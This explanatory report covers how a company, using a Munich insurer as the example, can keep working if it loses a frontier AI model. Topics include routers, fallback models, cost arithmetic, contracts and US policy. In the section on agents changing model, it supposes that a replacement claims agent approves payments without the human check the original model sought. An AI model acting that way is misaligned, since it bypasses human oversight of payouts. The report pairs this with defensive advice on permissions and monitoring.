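A routing layer is a program that stands between the insurer's applications and its models. An application sends a request with a label such as "read claim", and the router picks the model. To replace a model, the insurer changes one setting instead of fifty programs.

Компьютерра's *Что будет с продуктом, если Claude или OpenAI станут недоступны* (2026), a Russian guide that uses Fable 5 as its example, covers a connector to the API and a "circuit breaker". After, say, five failed requests to one model in a row, the circuit breaker switches traffic to the next model on the list and tries the old one again every few minutes.

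The router should also distinguish between kinds of error. Waiting a few seconds and retrying is sensible when a supplier is overloaded, but it would not have helped when Fable 5 was withdrawn for 18 days.

Moonshot's API accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which makes K3 easy to connect. The history of a conversation is harder to carry over. Each new message to K3 has to include its earlier reasoning and its calls to other software, so a router that saves only the visible answers will probably get worse results. If a different model started the conversation, there is no K3 reasoning to send, so restarting an unfinished job is safer than handing it over halfway.

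Greenberg Traurig warns that switching models may conflict with promises to customers, rules on handling data or the company's own validation procedures. The insurer should decide in advance which data may go to which model. Otherwise, the router could switch models within a minute, but compliance approval could take another three weeks.

### Measuring lost quality and rehearsing the switch

Public benchmarks don't measure how well K3 reads German garage bills, so the insurer needs its own test set, for example 300 old claims for which experienced staff have agreed on the right decision. Suppose the main model gets 94% of them right and the fallback 88%. The margin of error on that six-point gap is nearly five points either way, or somewhat less because both models read the same claims. The insurer can be fairly confident that the fallback is worse, but 300 claims would be too few to detect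 a two-point gap.

The insurer can then use the gap to estimate the extra work a cut-off would cause. If it handles 2,000 claims a day, a gap of six percentage points means 120 more wrong drafts a day. At 15 minutes each, correcting them would take 30 hours, so the insurer would need to move about four people to the claims department. It should repeat the test whenever a supplier changes a model, and keep the test claims private so that no developer trains on them.

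Woodward and Rogoyski want companies to test the switch regularly for security-critical work. The insurer could start by blocking its main model at the router for an hour on a quiet afternoon, and later for a whole working day. A rehearsal is likely to reveal mundane problems, such as an expired password for the second supplier or a scanning product missing from the list. These are much easier to fix during a planned test than at four on a Saturday morning, when Fable stopped responding in Munich.

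### Contract terms and staff nationality

HSF Kramer, another law firm, recommends reviewing vendor contracts for the risk of suddenly losing an important model. A contract cannot oblige a supplier to break the law, but it can reduce the disruption from a lawful withdrawal. The insurer can ask its supplier to report an order immediately, stop charging, and never substitute another model without saying so. It can ask software vendors which models their products use and how quickly they could replace them. It should also keep its own copies of its instructions to the model and records of past work, since it will need them to set up a replacement.

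Large suppliers may refuse to change their standard terms for one insurer, but a smaller software vendor that wants the business is more likely to agree.

If the insurer also has an office in Boston, its employees' nationality matters. A US subsidiary is a US person, so a more precise order than June's might let the subsidiary's American employees keep using the model but cut off the Munich office and any German employee in Boston on a work visa. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June episode to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which could help it apply such an order.

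In that case, if the router sent Munich's requests through Boston's account because Boston still had access, the insurer might be helping to carry out the export that the order prohibited. Greenberg Traurig suggests mapping which employees, contractors and affiliates can reach a model, including through automated workflows, and recording when access stopped and what replaced it. In Europe, the insurer needs a lawful reason to collect employees' nationalities. It can mostly avoid collecting them by blocking requests by office and checking individuals only in Boston.

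### What the fallback is worth

All the costs and losses in this calculation are invented. Suppose that losing the model costs the insurer $100,000 a day, a cut-off lasts 18 days, and a fallback would avoid 70% of the loss. The fallback costs $400,000 a year, which might pay for 16 chips spread over four years, electricity and part of the time of a few engineers. It then saves:

18 × $100,000 × 0.7 = $1.26 million per cut-off

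The insurer breaks even if the yearly probability of a cut-off is:

$400,000 ÷ $1,260,000 ≈ 32%

That is about one cut-off every three years. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Saved per cut-off | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.26 million | 32% |
| The loss is $300,000 a day | $3.78 million | 11% |
| The cut-off lasts 60 days | $4.2 million | 10% |
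| The cut-off lasts 5 days | $350,000 | Does not pay |
| The fallback avoids only 40% of the loss | $720,000 | 56% |
| The fallback also saves $250,000 a year in API fees | $1.26 million | 12% |
| The supplier's older model stays available and avoids half the loss | $360,000 | Does not pay |

The last row is the closest to what happened in June. If Opus 4.8 avoids half the loss at no cost, the insurer's own fallback avoids only a further 20 percentage points, worth $360,000. The fallback would cost more than this extra saving even if such a cut-off happened every year.

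The case for the fallback then rests on the risk of losing all of a supplier's models at once. If the chance of another cut-off like June's is 20% a year, protection against it is worth $72,000 a year. To justify the other $328,000, the yearly chance of losing all the models would have to be about 26%. That seems high for an event that has never happened, although an order is not the only possible cause. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI developers have borrowed heavily relative to their income, and that a fall in market confidence could put one out of business or lead to its sale.

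A second hosted supplier is much cheaper than buying chips. If it costs $60,000 a year to connect and test, and avoids the same 70% of the loss, it breaks even when the chance of losing the model in a given year is just under 5%. Most companies should therefore start with the router, the test set and a second supplier. Chips are then worth buying only to protect against losing both suppliers at once, unless the company can also use the chips for everyday work.

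Everyday use may decide whether a company keeps a fallback. Reuters reports that companies are becoming worried about per-token fees as they hand more work to agents, and that Orange cited Uber as having spent its 2026 token budget in four months. A company that runs routine tasks on its own chips saves on these fees and tests its fallback every day.

### Preparations since June

Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data company ChapsVision told Reuters in June that they already used American, Chinese and European models together. Siemens runs DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as well as Nvidia's Nemotron. ChapsVision said sovereignty meant having a credible alternative ready if someone cut off a key service. Renault lists DeepSeek among its suppliers but does not yet use it meaningfully, which suggests that a company with many listed models may still be unable to switch to any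 of them quickly.

None of these companies said it had dropped an American supplier because of the order. Capgemini, a French IT services group, said most AI providers were still working on alternatives to remote access because the European market was too big to lose.

Smaller American companies may have moved further. The Little Tech Association's letter included a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Nearly half of the companies that answered ran most of their live workloads on open-weight models. The association was lobbying to keep those models available, so it had reason to stress their popularity. Many of the companies rented the computing power from American providers.

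Most European businesses still put adoption and performance ahead of sovereignty, according to Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. The same article cites a survey by Veeam, a data-management company, in which 83% of chief executives felt pressure to speed up their AI and data projects but only 30% could see where their organisation's data came from and what it contained. Companies that lack this information will probably find the first step, listing their dependencies, harder than building a router.

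### NSPM-11

The US government has adopted much the same policy for itself. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, a week before the order to Anthropic, President Trump criticised earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He told the armed forces, intelligence services and other national security agencies to use commercial or open-source AI from a range of large and small suppliers. He gave them 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

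The agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system their personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump ordered them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year.

Woodward and Rogoyski observe that this posture, which the United States has adopted, is the one they recommend to states that depend on it. The Munich insurer can also use diverse suppliers. The clause against switching a system off is much less useful to the insurer than to the Pentagon, which mainly has to worry about the supplier itself. The insurer's supplier would have to obey an American order whatever the contract said.

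### Who says engineering is enough

In a statement published by Metro.cz as *Závislost na jednom AI modelu je riziko i pro firmy*, the Czech AI company Everbot recommends "orchestration" rather than relying on the best model from one supplier. An orchestration layer sends each task to the most suitable model and redirects it when one fails. Everbot's chief executive, Roman Berglowiec, accepts that a large Czech data centre makes sense over a period of years, but wants every company to prepare now, whatever happens to that project.

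Companies that sell AI tools, chips or services benefit when customers believe this. AMD's guide to running K3 is also an advertisement for its chips, and Hyperstack rents out chips. Carahsoft, which sells technology to American government agencies, described NSPM-11 to vendors as a "strong national-security AI demand signal".

They may still be right despite their interest. Woodward and Rogoyski, academics who declare no conflict of interest, recommend most of the same steps. The June episode also supports the argument. Other models kept working throughout, so a company with a tested router could have restored most of its service within minutes, while the G7 leaders' complaints did not bring Fable 5 back that week. Companies can also prepare without any government's agreement.

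But Woodward and Rogoyski claim only that preparation would make a withdrawal "degrade capability rather than remove it". The loss would be greatest on the hardest work. If the insurer's security team relied on a frontier model to find unknown vulnerabilities, K3 would be a poor substitute, and attackers might still have the better model. The insurer would still depend on imported chips, though an embargo would take years to hurt it.

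### When an agent changes model

Switching models carries a further risk when the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions as well as write text. Suppose the insurer lets its claims agent pay up to €2,000 without human approval. The main model may have asked a person when a photograph was unclear, while its replacement approves the claim. Moonshot warned users of K3 about this kind of behaviour.

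Benchmarks are only partly reassuring. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE with Moonshot's own agent software and 67.3 with another developer's, so its ability to complete those tasks hardly depended on which of the two it used. But such scores count only finished tasks, so they don't show whether an agent did damage along the way, such as deleting a file.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend giving agents narrow credentials and permissions that the company can revoke, dividing up the network, and monitoring agents closely enough to notice when one is out of control. The insurer could also have the router withdraw the agent's authority to pay whenever the model changes, and restore it after staff have checked a few hundred of the new model's decisions. Claims would take longer until then, and the insurer should account for the delay when estimating how much loss the fallback avoids.

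### Companies too small for a fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that millions of small and medium-sized businesses have little control over any of this but will suffer most from it. Suppose an insurance broker with 20 employees would lose $2,000 a day, which is another invented figure. A fallback that avoided 70% of an 18-day loss would save it $25,200. Even if the yearly probability of such a loss were 32%, the broker should spend no more than about $8,000 a year on the fallback.

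That would pay for a second account and an occasional test, or a small model on a good office computer, but not for a server that can run K3. The broker probably uses AI mostly through software it buys, so its best protection may be to choose vendors that have prepared.

Fifty such brokers could share the $400,000 fallback for $8,000 each. But they would all need it on the same day, unlike ordinary insurance policyholders, so it would have to be big enough to serve all of them at once.
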